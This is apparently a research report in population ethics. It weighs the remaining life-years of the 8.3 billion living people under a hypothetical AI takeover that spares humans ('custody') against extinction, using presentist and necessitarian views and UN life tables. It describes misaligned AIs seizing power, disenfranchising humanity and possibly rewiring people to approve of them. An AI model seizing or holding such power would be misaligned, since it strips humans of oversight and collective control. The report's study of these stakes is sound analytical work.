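# The eight billion lives AI custody would spare: their value on presentist and necessitarian views

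## The comparison and its parts

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems that humans do not control seize effectively all power. Such systems could leave people alive, although much of the writing on extreme risks from AI focuses on human extinction. The roughly 8.3 billion people now living would lose the rest of their lives in an extinction, but not in a takeover that spared them. How much this difference matters is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Two views in that field, presentism and necessitarianism, do not count merely possible future people, so they put almost all the weight on the remaining years of people alive today.

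### Three outcomes

The people now alive face one of three outcomes. Humans may keep control of AI, in which case people live the lives they would ordinarily have had. AI systems may take over and keep humans alive but give them no say in how the world is run, an outcome called custody here. Or AI systems may take over and every human dies, which is extinction.

The definition of takeover comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It covers takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning systems that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. It excludes power that AIs gain by paying or trading with humans, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. "Loss of control" is a looser phrase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate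 outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which could be true of systems that never govern anything. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), extinction does not always follow even where humans can never regain control, and the possibilities range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Custody therefore covers very different conditions. Redwood Research mentions both AIs that boil the oceans through industrial expansion while keeping humans alive in a shelter and AIs that give up more to preserve the Earth. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines terms for sorting such cases. AI systems dominate people when they hold illegitimate power to make those people do things they otherwise would not. They incapacitate people when they undermine the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes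 getting food and shelter and forming social connections. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation.

Custody is by definition complete disenfranchisement, but the degree of incapacitation can vary. Bales describes an AI system that grows rich and employs people, and notes that AIs could guard against human interference by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People in that world might keep most of their daily freedom. In this comparison, then, loss of control means only that humans can no longer decide collectively what happens to them.

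Extinction also disenfranchises humanity, since the dead have no influence. Because both takeover outcomes involve this loss of collective power, it cannot by itself make one better than the other. It matters to the comparison through its effect on the lives of people in custody.

Extinction here means that everyone dies in the takeover or its immediate aftermath, so that each living person loses all remaining years. Redwood Research uses a broader definition, under which a takeover causes extinction if every human is dead because of it within 300 years. That is reasonable for someone interested in the fate of the species, but it would let everyone now alive die of old age first. For the people now living, such a slow ending is no different from custody, so an outcome in which AI systems let the living grow old but permit no more births counts here as custody. Redwood Research also counts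 as dead anyone whom an AI alters, without informed consent, into an extremely different person. This report keeps that rule, so a population that AIs had rewired to approve of them would not count as spared.

### What possible future people change

Greaves's *Population axiology* defines totalism as the view that one state of affairs is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, summed over everyone who ever lives. Totalism makes no distinction between extending a life and starting one, so in an example from *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018), bringing someone into existence for 50 happy years is just as good as adding 50 happy years to the life of someone already here. Present people are then a very small part of the total. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good* cites an estimate that 625 quadrillion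 people could ever be born, about 75 million for each person now alive.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, the step from peace to the 99 per cent war is far larger than the step from there to extinction. If all generations count equally, Parfit argued, the last step is the larger, because extinction forecloses every generation after it; *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the contrast. In the case of AI takeover the totalist's large gap falls in a different place. A takeover of either kind removes the long future from human hands, and Redwood Research expects that even one without extinction would leave that future much less good. For a totalist, then, most of what is at stake probably lies between human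 control and takeover, and the years custody gives back to the living are a small correction. (A custody that lasted for ages and allowed births would add future people of its own, and a totalist would have to count them.)

Presentism is the view that only people who exist at the time of choice count in ranking outcomes. Necessitarianism is the view that only people who exist on every available option count. Greaves finds both deeply implausible because of what they leave out. The 625 quadrillion future lives don't count on either view. Nobody is born after extinction, so anyone not yet conceived is missing from at least one of the three outcomes, and nearly the same people therefore count on both views here. The eight billion lives, a small correction for the totalist, become close to the whole difference between custody and extinction.

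### The formula

For the people who count, custody exceeds extinction by

N × s × R × q

N is the number of people counted. The share spared, s, is the fraction of them who survive the takeover. Redwood Research guesses that about half would. R is the average number of years each survivor lives in custody, and q is the average quality weight of those years. A life-year is one year lived by one person. A quality weight measures how good a year is for the person living it, where 1 is a typical year today and 0 is a year no better than being dead.

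Multiplying years by quality comes from health economics. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard measure, the quality-adjusted life year, as time alive multiplied by a weight on which 1 is perfect health, 0 is being dead, and some states fall below zero. The weight q is broader, covering everything that makes a year good or bad for a person, including freedom. A q of 1 is an ordinary year, with its usual aches and worries, rather than a year in perfect health.

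Conditions may change during custody. *People in states worse than dead* explains that health economists handle such changes by multiplying the length of each period by its weight and adding the results. Suppose someone lives 36 years in custody, the first 6 in upheaval at a weight of 0.3 and the other 30 in settled conditions at 0.9. The total is 1.8 plus 27, or 28.8, and dividing by 36 gives an average weight of 0.8.

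The product form relies on assumptions that Turner and colleagues call restrictive. One is that the weight of a state does not depend on how long it lasts. That may fail in custody, where people might adapt to supervision over the decades or find the fortieth year worse than the first. Another is risk neutrality about length of life, so that a three-in-four chance of 36 years is worth the same as a certain 27. Adding up across people requires a third assumption, that a quality-adjusted year has the same value whoever lives it. None of these is obviously true, but they let readers identify which quantity a disagreement is about.

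The formula sets extinction at zero because nobody has any further welfare after it. Extinction is still a harm compared with human control, since everyone loses the welfare they would otherwise have had. The formula omits the pain and fear of dying, both for those who die in an extinction and for those killed in a takeover that leads to custody. Lewis allows, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, that extinction might impose other harms beyond lost years of life, and the formula omits these too. Counting any such harm to living people would widen the gap in custody's favour.

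### The retained share

The product N × s × R × q measures custody against extinction. To measure it against the lives people would have had under human control, divide by the welfare of those lives. The result is the retained share, the fraction of existing people's expected future welfare that survives a takeover:

retained share = s × (custody years ÷ ordinary remaining years) × (custody quality ÷ ordinary quality)

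The last term is a ratio, so 1 can stand for either perfect health or a typical year without changing the term's value. The position of zero does matter, because if people judge that a life stops being worth living at a higher level than the scale assumes, life in custody loses proportionally more value than ordinary life does.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the outcomes for existing people using the same components. He takes 40 years as a rough average of remaining life, assigns one quality weight to life before superintelligence and another to life after it, and notes that his probability of doom can represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies, which is 1 − s. He asks whether and when to launch superintelligence, and his main calculations give no value to a launch that goes wrong. He notes, however, that the tolerable probability of misaligned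 superintelligence could be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction, since some or all people might survive misaligned superintelligence. The retained share measures what those survivors would have.

The "ordinary" remaining years in the formula are those of present-day life expectancy. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Thirty-six years of custody would be a small fraction of that, but it is most of the 40 years people can expect without such medicine. The choice of baseline does not change the gap between custody and extinction, because that gap does not depend on human control.

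### Three invented people

A hypothetical population consists of three people aged 10, 40 and 75, who would live another 68, 40 and 12 years under human control. That makes 120 life-years, an average of 40 each, all at a quality weight of 1. In a takeover, each person has a three-in-four chance of surviving, and custody then shortens the survivors' remaining years by a tenth and lowers the quality weight to 0.8.

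| Age | Years left under human control | Years left in custody, if spared | Expected years in custody, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 61.2 | 36.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 36.0 | 21.6 |
| 75 | 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| All three | 120 | 108.0 | 64.8 |

The formula gives the same total, 3 × 0.75 × 36 × 0.8 = 64.8. The retained share is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.54. Custody is better than extinction by the equivalent of 64.8 ordinary years and worse than human control by 55.2. The child accounts for more than half of what custody preserves.

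The averages can be misleading when a takeover kills people of some ages more than others. Suppose it kills exactly one of the three people, so that s is two-thirds, and custody is otherwise as before. If the 75-year-old dies, the other two keep 77.8 quality-adjusted years between them. If the child dies, the survivors keep 37.4, about half as many, although the number of deaths is the same. The formula is correct in both cases provided that R is the average for the survivors and the ordinary remaining years are the average for everyone.

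The size of the difference between custody and extinction for the real population depends on all four quantities, and N and R are much easier to estimate than s and q. Whether custody is better than extinction at all depends on q, because N, s and R cannot be negative. If loss of control makes people's years worse but still worth living, it reduces the difference, as it did when q fell from 1 to 0.8. At q = 0 the three people would be no better off in custody than dead, and below zero they would be worse off. With q at −0.2 and everything else unchanged, the total for the three is −16.2, and a takeover that spared all of them would be worse still, at −21.6, because more people would suffer it. Redwood Research acknowledges that some outcomes for people now alive could be worse than death. The formula does not show how likely those outcomes are, or how far an ordinary life without collective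 control would fall short of an ordinary life today.

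## Which people the two views count

Presentism and necessitarianism build on a slogan that the philosopher Jan Narveson coined in 1973: we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". According to Greaves, Narveson also held that morality concerns how we treat whatever people there are, while preferring a larger or smaller population is a matter of taste. Later philosophers tried to turn this idea into a rule for ranking outcomes. In *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, Arrhenius gives one such rule as a slogan: an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for people. The slogan doesn't specify which people count, and the answer determines N, the number of people counted.

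### Who is extra

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, classifies person-affecting views by which people they treat as extra, meaning people whose welfare does not matter in the same way as everyone else's. Presentism treats future people as extra, while necessitarianism treats people as extra if their existence depends on the choice being made. A baby who will be born next year whatever anyone decides is extra on presentism but not on necessitarianism.

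According to Greaves, presentism has few if any serious defenders. Greaves notes that some of David Heyd's remarks sound presentist but take a necessitarian form elsewhere in the same article. Necessitarianism has somewhat more support. Heyd explicitly advocated it in 1992, and Peter Singer discusses it sympathetically, under the name "the prior existence view", without strongly advocating it.

Actualism counts everyone who actually exists at some time, including people who will exist because of the choice. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, finds the idea in W. V. Quine, who held that future people's interests matter only if those people will actually exist. On this view, happy children born under AI custody add to its advantage over extinction if custody happens, but not if extinction happens, because then they never exist. Greaves objects that whether one outcome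 is better than another should not depend on which of them happens.

Comparativism takes outcomes two at a time and treats as extra anyone who exists in only one of the pair. When custody and extinction are the only options, it counts the same people as necessitarianism. (The word has a second use. In Greaves's 2015 seminar notes, *Week 3*, comparativism is the thesis that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.)

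### When the choice and the takeover coincide

Suppose that a takeover is under way and that someone's choice will determine whether it ends in custody or extinction. Presentism counts everyone alive at that moment. Necessitarianism counts them too, because a person exists in an outcome if they live at any time in its history, so people who die in the takeover still exist in the extinction outcome. A woman who dies in it at 40 has a life of 40 years in that outcome and might have one of 76 years in custody. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise treats being killed as having a low level of lifetime welfare.

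Both outcomes therefore contain all of the roughly 8.3 billion existing people, and differ for them only in how long and how well they live. Adding human control as a third option doesn't change this, since the same people exist there too. Strictly, necessitarianism also counts the dead, who exist on every option, but no choice now alters how their lives went. Children conceived but not yet born are a borderline case that depends on when a person begins to exist, but either both views count them or neither does.

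Real decisions usually involve risk. Deploying an AI system, for example, might carry some chance of custody and some chance of extinction. Thornley considers it an open question how person-affecting views should handle risk. The question is hardest for people who would exist only under some outcomes. Everyone now alive exists whatever the outcome, so both views count them.

### A takeover in 2046

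The two views can count different people if the choice between custody and extinction is made before the takeover. Suppose the takeover happens in 2046, when a girl born in 2034 would be 12. If the choice is not made until then, she is already alive and exists under either option, so both views count her, along with everyone else then living.

If someone makes the choice today, presentism leaves out a girl born between now and the takeover in 2046. It counts only people alive now. Of these, only those who live until 2046 have anything to lose in the takeover, and they will all be at least 20 by then. Necessitarianism counts the girl if she is born on every option, which could happen if today's choice had no effects before 2046. For example, an engineer might set a hidden switch in a system that will take over in twenty years, where the switch affects only whether the system then spares people.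 The same children are born in the meantime either way, so necessitarianism counts all of them, even though presentism counts none.

Few real choices leave the identities of future people unchanged. From the day it takes effect, a law that slows AI development leads many people to work different hours, take jobs in different cities and meet different partners. Even a couple who would have met anyway will probably have a different child if they conceive a month later, from a different egg and sperm. These effects spread, and after some years nearly every new child is someone who would not have existed had the law failed. Strict necessitarianism therefore doesn't count the girl born in 2034 on one option or the child born in her place on the other, since neither exists on both options. It counts only the people alive today and the few children conceived before the law affected their parents,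 who are almost the same people presentism counts.

Necessitarians who find this too narrow can adopt a wider view. Thornley calls a view narrow if it matches people across outcomes only by identity, and wide if it also pairs different people. On a wide view, the girl can be paired with a child who exists in her place, and the welfare of both matters. A wide necessitarian choosing today counts whoever is alive in 2046, up to the number of people who would exist whichever option is chosen.

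| When the choice is made | Presentism | Strict necessitarianism | Wide necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2046 | Everyone alive in 2046 | Everyone alive in 2046 | Everyone alive in 2046 |
| Today, with no effects before 2046 | People alive today | Everyone alive in 2046 | Everyone alive in 2046 |
| Today, with ordinary effects | People alive today | People alive today and a few early births | People alive today and whoever fills the later places |

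The wide reading adds the youngest people, who have the most years to lose, so the choice of reading matters more the later the takeover happens.

The wide reading can be made exact in more than one way. *Repugnance and replacement* multiplies the average welfare of the contingent people in an outcome by the smallest number of contingent people in any outcome, then adds the total welfare of the necessary people. Suppose that two children are born before 2046 on each option, different children each time. Under extinction each has had 10 good years when the takeover comes, and under custody each has 70. They contribute 20 to the value of extinction and 140 to the value of custody. If two more children are born in custody, with 30 good years each, the average falls to 50 and the contribution to 100, although nobody is worse off. A wide view that paired only the children born before the takeover,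 and treated later births as extra, would avoid this odd result.

### Lives begun in custody

When the choice is made at the time of the takeover, neither strict view gives weight to a life that begins in custody. If the AI systems allowed a billion births, this would not change how much better custody is than extinction on either view, whether every child flourished or suffered from birth to death.

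The same goes for new artificial minds. *Repugnance and replacement* compares two worlds. In the first, 8 billion present humans and a trillion future humans each have lifetime welfare of 1,000. In the second, the 8 billion die early, at welfare 10, the trillion future humans are never born, and 11 trillion artificial minds live at 10,000 each. Presentism and narrow necessitarianism reject the replacement however well the artificial minds live. Wide views will usually favour it, since each of the trillion future humans has a counterpart who is ten times better off. Anyone who adopts the wide reading in order to count the children of 2046 also allows artificial minds to take the place of future humans.

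The indifference to suffering is harder to accept than the indifference to happiness. Thornley describes Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives from being created. If extra people count for nothing, she acts wrongly. Many philosophers therefore prefer asymmetric views, which count the bad lives of extra people but not the good ones. Thornley interprets the necessitarian view that Singer discusses as asymmetric.

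Treating good and bad new lives differently can reverse the ranking of custody and extinction. Custody was worth 64.8 quality-adjusted years to the three invented people aged 10, 40 and 75. Suppose that it also brings five births, four of them lives worth 30 such years each and one worth −70. The strict views ignore all five, so the total stays at 64.8. *Repugnance and replacement* describes a variant that counts bad new lives and ignores good ones, which lowers the total to −5.2 and puts extinction ahead. In a milder variant, good new lives can cancel bad ones but any surplus is ignored. The four good lives are worth 120 years together, which cancels the −70 and returns the total to 64.8.

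On the harsher variant, the value of custody depends heavily on how long it lasts. If even a small fraction of new lives were bad, then over enough centuries those lives would outweigh anything the eight billion survivors gained. A long future under human control would rank as worse than extinction for the same reason, so the variant is little help in identifying what is distinctively bad about custody. On the milder variant, births count against custody only if the new lives are bad on the whole.

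### Whether a date of birth can matter so much

Presentism gives full weight to a baby born an hour before the decision and none to a baby born an hour after it. Greaves compares two possible future populations of equal size, one living in bliss and the other in hell. Everyone in both is a future person, so presentism ranks the two outcomes as equally good, which Greaves calls obviously absurd. Thornley reports another case from a journal referee, in which present people will live wonderful lives whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person accepts the small pain of scratching a finger. Views that forbid harming existing people to create additional good lives would forbid scratching the finger.

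The best defence of presentism in *Week 3* treats morality as agent-relative, so that each person's concern extends to a "moral club" of contemporaries. People do seem to owe more to those they share a world with. But ordinary partiality towards family or compatriots rarely means that outsiders count for nothing, and the bliss and hell case depends only on their counting for something.

Necessitarians have a better answer, because they count any child who will be born whatever happens, however distant the birth. They leave out people whose existence depends on the choice itself, but they can say that declining to create someone leaves no existing person worse off. A supporter of either view might also accept a modest duty not to disregard the people one creates. That duty would make it wrong to bring about the hellish future without requiring anyone to create happy people, but accepting it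 means giving up the claim that only present or necessary people count.

These cases challenge the zero weight that the two views give to the people they leave out. They don't cast doubt on the importance of existing people, so the years that custody gives back to the living matter as much as before, but those years may not be all that is at stake.

### Verdicts that change with time

A presentist assessing the 2046 takeover today gives the girl born in 2034 no weight. In 2046 the same presentist gives her full weight, although neither she nor the takeover has changed. Such shifts can defeat the choosers' own aims. *Repugnance and replacement* borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which a million people have welfare of 100 each. They could reach 101 by adding 99 million people at welfare 1. In another possible future, the same 100 million people all have 3. Counting only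 themselves, the original million choose the future that gives them 101. Once the newcomers exist, everyone counts, and the future in which everyone has 3 is better because welfare is equal and totals 300 million rather than 200 million. They ought then to switch to it if they still can, which would reduce the original million from 101 each to 3.

People who foresee such a switch can lose out by avoiding it. In a case from Gustafsson, the chooser can either let Alice live alone with welfare of 3 or create Bob. If Bob is created, the chooser must later choose between 2 for Alice with 5 for Bob, and 4 for Alice with 1 for Bob. Both people count once Bob exists, so the chooser would take the larger total and Alice would get 2. The chooser foresees this and doesn't create Bob, so Alice gets 3 when she could have had 4. Gustafsson uses the case against actualism, but it also works against necessitarianism,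 since Alice is the only necessary person at the start and both are necessary later.

Some of the shifting is defensible. Parents acquire duties when a child arrives, and nobody thinks their earlier freedom was a mistake. One objection is that someone with shifting preferences can be led through a series of bad trades. *Week 3* records the reply that this won't happen if they foresee it. Alice's case suggests that foresight limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it.

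Necessitarianism has a related problem even at a single moment, because its ranking of two outcomes can depend on what other options are available. Suppose, using the numbers in *Week 3*, that a harsher form of custody gives the present population a welfare of 10 each and their children 1 each, while a kinder form gives everyone 9. If extinction is also an option, the children are not necessary people, so only the present population counts and the harsher custody ranks higher, by 10 to 9. If extinction is not an option and the same children would be born either way, they count too, and with groups of equal size the kinder custody ranks higher, by 18 to 11.

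Greaves notes that some philosophers, among them Christopher Meacham, think this kind of dependence may be a virtue in a theory of population ethics. A more practical answer is a two-step procedure that *Repugnance and replacement* takes from the economist Partha Dasgupta. It first discards any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, then picks the remaining outcome that is best for the necessary people. The first step discards the harsh custody, and the second compares the kinder one with extinction, considering only the interests of the present population. In Huemer's example, the procedure discards the unequal future and leaves the founders at 100. The procedure is fragile, though, because a single additional birth in one of the outcomes makes the numbers unequal, and the first step then discards nothing.

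### Non-identity

Whether to read necessitarianism narrowly or widely is an old question about acts that affect both who will exist and how well they will live. Derek Parfit named it the non-identity problem. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that both readings fail when applied to it. Suppose one can create Amy with a barely good life, at welfare 1, or Bobby with a wonderful life, at welfare 100. Narrow views permit creating Amy. Now suppose one can also create both at 10. If creating Amy alone is still permissible, one may reject an option that is better for her and whose only other effect is to add another good life. If creating both is permissible, one may lower Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life. If only creating Bobby is permissible, then adding an option that is itself wrong to choose makes it wrong to create Amy, which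 was permissible before.

Wide views require creating Bobby rather than Amy in the two-person case, but they face a problem when the decisions are separate. Suppose that pulling one lever creates Amy and pulling a second lever later prevents Bobby from existing. A person-affecting view permits each pull on its own. But if someone ties the levers together, the choice is between Amy and Bobby, and wide views imply that pulling is wrong. Supporters of wide views must let right and wrong depend either on whether the levers are tied together or on past choices. If past choices matter, a parent who had a less happy child decades ago must now have a happier one.

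A growing number of defenders of narrow views accept that creating Amy is permissible in the original case, but that doesn't settle what they should do when creating both children is also an option. For wide views, Thornley considers Olle Risberg's suggestion that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both children and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case that has four buttons, one for each possibility. Risberg's principle would then permit creating Amy alone even though Bobby alone was available, contrary to the spirit of a wide view. Another reply appeals to resolute choice, the policy of choosing a permissible plan and keeping to it, which makes past decisions relevant in a principled way. Thornley allows that past decisions may matter in other cases but sees no reason for them to matter here, since Amy's life is already settled and Bobby's would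 be the same whatever came before.

If the takeover happens at the time of choice, narrow and wide views agree about all of the eight billion, so the dilemma does not change the count. It does matter for the 2046 takeover, where a necessitarian choosing today has to choose between the narrow and wide readings. Thornley goes further and concludes that, other things equal, people are required to create good lives. If that is correct, happy births in custody have value that both strict views leave out.

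### Fission

Thornley's other argument uses an imaginary operation. Surgeons divide Anna's brain and place each half in a replica of her body, and two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up with her memories and character. Without the operation, Anna's life has welfare of 80. With it, she has 70 beforehand, and Lefty and Righty each have 100 afterwards. If both of them are extra, person-affecting views permit or even require leaving Anna whole, although the operation seems better for her. If neither is extra, their welfare counts in full, and a view that adds up welfare must then favour splitting people with wonderful lives into a vast number whose lives are barely worth living. Critics of totalism object to its very similar implication that enough barely good lives outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Thornley argues that counting Lefty and Righty at half weight does not help, because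 it can still favour leaving Anna whole when splitting would be better for her.

A defender can reply that splitting, unlike creating strangers, benefits the person who is split. Thornley responds that the resulting people matter too, and that each has a poor life while being connected to someone who would otherwise have had a wonderful one. A defender could also blame the adding up of welfare, but a totalist could adopt whatever rule replaced it. The argument weakens one reason for preferring person-affecting views to totalism, which is that they avoid totalism's least attractive conclusions, but it does not show that existing people matter less.

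Nobody now alive can split into several people, so fission leaves the count at about 8.3 billion unless AI systems learn to copy people. If they did so while people were in their custody, a view that doesn't treat copies as additional people would have to count every copy's years. The years that eight billion human bodies have left would then no longer limit how valuable custody could be.

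## How many years of life are at stake

At today's death rates, the people alive in 2026 have about 372 billion years of life left in total, or 44.8 years each on average. N × R equals this total if custody spares everyone and neither shortens lives nor greatly extends them.

### Adding up the years

The calculation needs the number of people at each age and the average number of years they have left. Both come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN's latest official estimates and projections. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* lists the projected population for 1 July 2026 in five-year age groups, which total 8.30 billion people. The statistics website GeoRank reproduces the UN's world life table for the same year.

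To build a life table, demographers take an imaginary group of newborns and apply the death rate at each age in turn. At 2026 rates, 2.59 per cent die in their first year and 0.34 per cent of the survivors die in their second. 89.1 per cent of the original group reach 50 and 49 per cent reach 80. Remaining life expectancy at 50 is 30 years, which is the total number of years the group lives after age 50 divided by the number who reach that age.

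Each five-year age group then contributes its number of people multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at the middle of the group. The 642 million children under 5 have about 73.6 years left each, which makes 47.3 billion life-years. The 463 million people aged 50 to 54 have about 27.9 years each, or 12.9 billion. Adding all the groups gives these totals:

| Age | People (billions) | Average years left | Life-years (billions) | Share of people | Share of life-years |
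|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 2.67 | 66.6 | 177.5 | 32% | 48% |
| 20–39 | 2.43 | 48.1 | 117.1 | 29% | 31% |
| 40–59 | 1.94 | 30.5 | 59.2 | 23% | 16% |
| 60–79 | 1.09 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 13% | 5% |
| 80 and over | 0.17 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 2% | 0.3% |
| All | 8.30 | 44.8 | 372.0 | 100% | 100% |

Using the midpoint of each group introduces little error. Repeating the sum for each sex with its own life table gives 181 billion life-years for men and 191 billion for women, which again totals 372 billion. Women have 46.2 years left on average and men 43.3. The UN's inputs are less certain than the arithmetic because the 2026 figures are projections made in 2024. Visic expects the next revision in July 2027.

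### Why subtracting the average age gives too little

A common shortcut for estimating how many years people have left is to subtract their average age from life expectancy at birth. The average age in the UN's 2026 figures is about 34.3 and life expectancy at birth is 73.8, so the shortcut gives 39.5 years per person. That is 5.3 years too low, an undercount of about 44 billion life-years across 8.3 billion people.

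Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth understates the years they have left, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, whereas everyone now alive has already survived to their present age. A newborn can expect to live to 73.8, a 20-year-old to 77.3, a 50-year-old to 80, and an 80-year-old to 88.5. The subtraction gives the 80-year-old minus six years instead of eight and a half, and a ten-year-old 63.8 years instead of 66.8.

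The mistake is largest where many people die early. Life expectancy at birth in Nigeria is 55.0 years, the lowest in the world according to Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*. But a Nigerian who has reached 30 can expect to live to about 67.

Bostrom uses a version of the same shortcut to get his average of 40 remaining years. He subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounds the difference to 40. The median age is about three years below the mean, so using it corrects part of the underestimate, but rounding down undoes most of that correction. At 40 years each, the total would be 332 billion years. The underestimate hardly affects his simplest comparison, between 40 years and 1,400, but it matters more when the alternative to extinction is an ordinary lifespan in custody.

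### Lewis's estimate

In 2018 Lewis estimated what preventing extinction is worth on person-affecting views, and knew of no earlier attempt. Lewis subtracted the mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, which gives an average of 32.5 years lost per person if everyone died tomorrow. For 7.6 billion people, that is 247 billion life-years, which Lewis called a very naive figure.

The new total is one and a half times the old one. Of the 12.3 extra years per person, 5.3 come from using remaining life expectancy at each age instead of the shortcut, and 3.3 come from the higher life expectancy at birth in the 2026 table. The other 3.7 come from using a lower mean age. Lewis seems to have set the mean age too high, since the world's population has aged since 2018 and its mean age is still only about 34. The total is also larger because the population has grown by 700 million.

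Lewis then estimated the cost of saving life-years by reducing extinction risk. The estimate was based on a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 per year. Following Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Lewis also assumed that spending $1 billion every year would cut the century's risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. Each year of spending would then reduce the risk by about 1.3 in a million, saving about 330,000 life-years in expectation.

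The model's cost per life-year ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000. The mean is higher, presumably because the model used ranges of values, and very high costs in cases where the money achieves little pull the average up. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk compares badly with the best global health programmes but well with marginal health spending in rich countries.

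Using 372 billion life-years instead of 247 billion, with everything else unchanged, would lower the mean price to about $6,100. The assumptions about risk matter far more than this correction. Lewis thought the estimates of both the level of risk and the scope for reducing it were conservative, and making either ten times larger would cut the price to a tenth. The price applies only to preventing extinction so that people go on living as they do now, not to replacing extinction with AI custody.

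A comment on Lewis's post describes an earlier model that produced almost the same total. It assumed 9.8 billion people in 2050 and a loss of 25 quality-adjusted years for each death, or 245 billion years in all. The agreement is accidental, because that model assumed many more people with fewer years each. Twenty-five years is also low for 2050, even with an older population, unless an ordinary year counts as well under one quality-adjusted year.

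### Falling death rates

The 372 billion figure comes from a period life table, which uses the death rates of a single year. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at 15* defines period life expectancy as the average remaining lifespan of a hypothetical group who face that year's death rates for the rest of their lives. A girl who is 10 in 2026 will turn 70 in 2086, but the table uses the 2.41 per cent annual risk of death that 70-year-olds face now.

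A cohort life table follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates of each year they live through. For people still alive, demographers must project the later rates. Period figures tend to be lower than cohort figures, as Disabled World's *Average Life Expectancy by Country* explains, because they leave out future improvements in mortality. An unusually bad year can also distort them. World life expectancy at birth fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, during the pandemic, so a period table for 2021 would have understated how long people had left to live.

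The United Nations expects life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. Older people should live longer too. A man of 65 can now expect to live another 16.4 years and a woman another 19.3. Inter Press Service reports projections of 21 years for men and 23 for women in 2100, about double the 1950 figures.

If the gain after 65 comes steadily, it adds about 12 billion life-years to what the present population has left, or nearly a year and a half each. Most of it goes to the young. A child under 5 gains almost three years, after allowing for the chance of dying before 65, while a 50-year-old gains less than one. Lower death rates before 65 would add more, so 372 billion is a cautious estimate of the life-years people would have under human control. It remains the baseline here because it doesn't require forecasting medical progress, and nobody knows whether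 that progress would continue in custody.

The average number of years people have left can rise even as a population ages. The demographers Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov showed this in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, published in *Nature* in 2005. Using past data and forecasts for Germany, Japan and the United States, they found that a population whose median age is rising can go through periods of growing younger, if the measure of age accounts for the years people have left.

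The same has happened worldwide. According to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), the median age rose from 22.2 in 1950 to 31.1 in 2026, while life expectancy at birth rose from 46.4 to 73.8. Subtracting median age from life expectancy gives about 24 years left in 1950 and 43 now. This method exaggerates the increase because it is least accurate when many children die, as they did in 1950. Even so, people today are older on average and have more years ahead of them.

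### Who holds the years

People under about 21 are a third of the population but have half of all the remaining life-years. Those aged 60 and over are 15 per cent of the population and have 5 per cent of the years. If a takeover killed everyone aged 60 or over, about 1.26 billion people would lose 18 billion life-years between them. If it instead killed every child under 10, a similar number of people, 1.31 billion, would lose 93 billion.

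The years at stake are split more evenly between rich and poor than differences in life expectancy suggest. Life expectancy at birth is nearly 82 in high-income countries and 64 in low-income countries, according to DevelopmentAid's *Highest and lowest life expectancy by country*. But poorer populations are usually much younger. Africa has a median age of 19.5 and a life expectancy at birth of 64.8, while Europe's figures are 43.1 and 79.9. Subtracting median age from life expectancy, which is good enough for a rough comparison, gives Africans about 45 remaining years on average and Europeans about 37.

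Africa therefore has about a fifth of the world's remaining life-years and 19 per cent of its population. Europe has about 8 per cent of the life-years and 9 per cent of the population, and Asia has nearly three-fifths of both. A takeover that spared people at random would preserve life-years in roughly these proportions.

Remaining life expectancy at the same age also varies widely between countries. A 30-year-old can expect 57 more years in Monaco, where life expectancy is highest, and 37 in Nigeria. The total of 372 billion years assumes that these differences persist, along with the early deaths that better medicine or less poverty could prevent. AI systems that gave everyone in custody the same good medical care would add far more years in Nigeria than in Monaco. If they instead let health services collapse, the largest losses might be in rich countries, where many people depend on advanced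 treatment.

### Takeovers in 2046 and 2076

For a presentist choosing today, a later takeover threatens fewer life-years, because some of today's people will have died by then and the rest will be older. The presentist multiplies the number of people in each age group by their chance of surviving until the takeover and by the years they would then have left, then adds the results. A child now under 5 has a 98 per cent chance of living another twenty years and would then have about 55 years left, which gives 53.8 expected years after 2046. Someone now in their early seventies has an 18 per cent chance of living until then and would have fewer than four years left, so the takeover threatens less than one expected year of their life.

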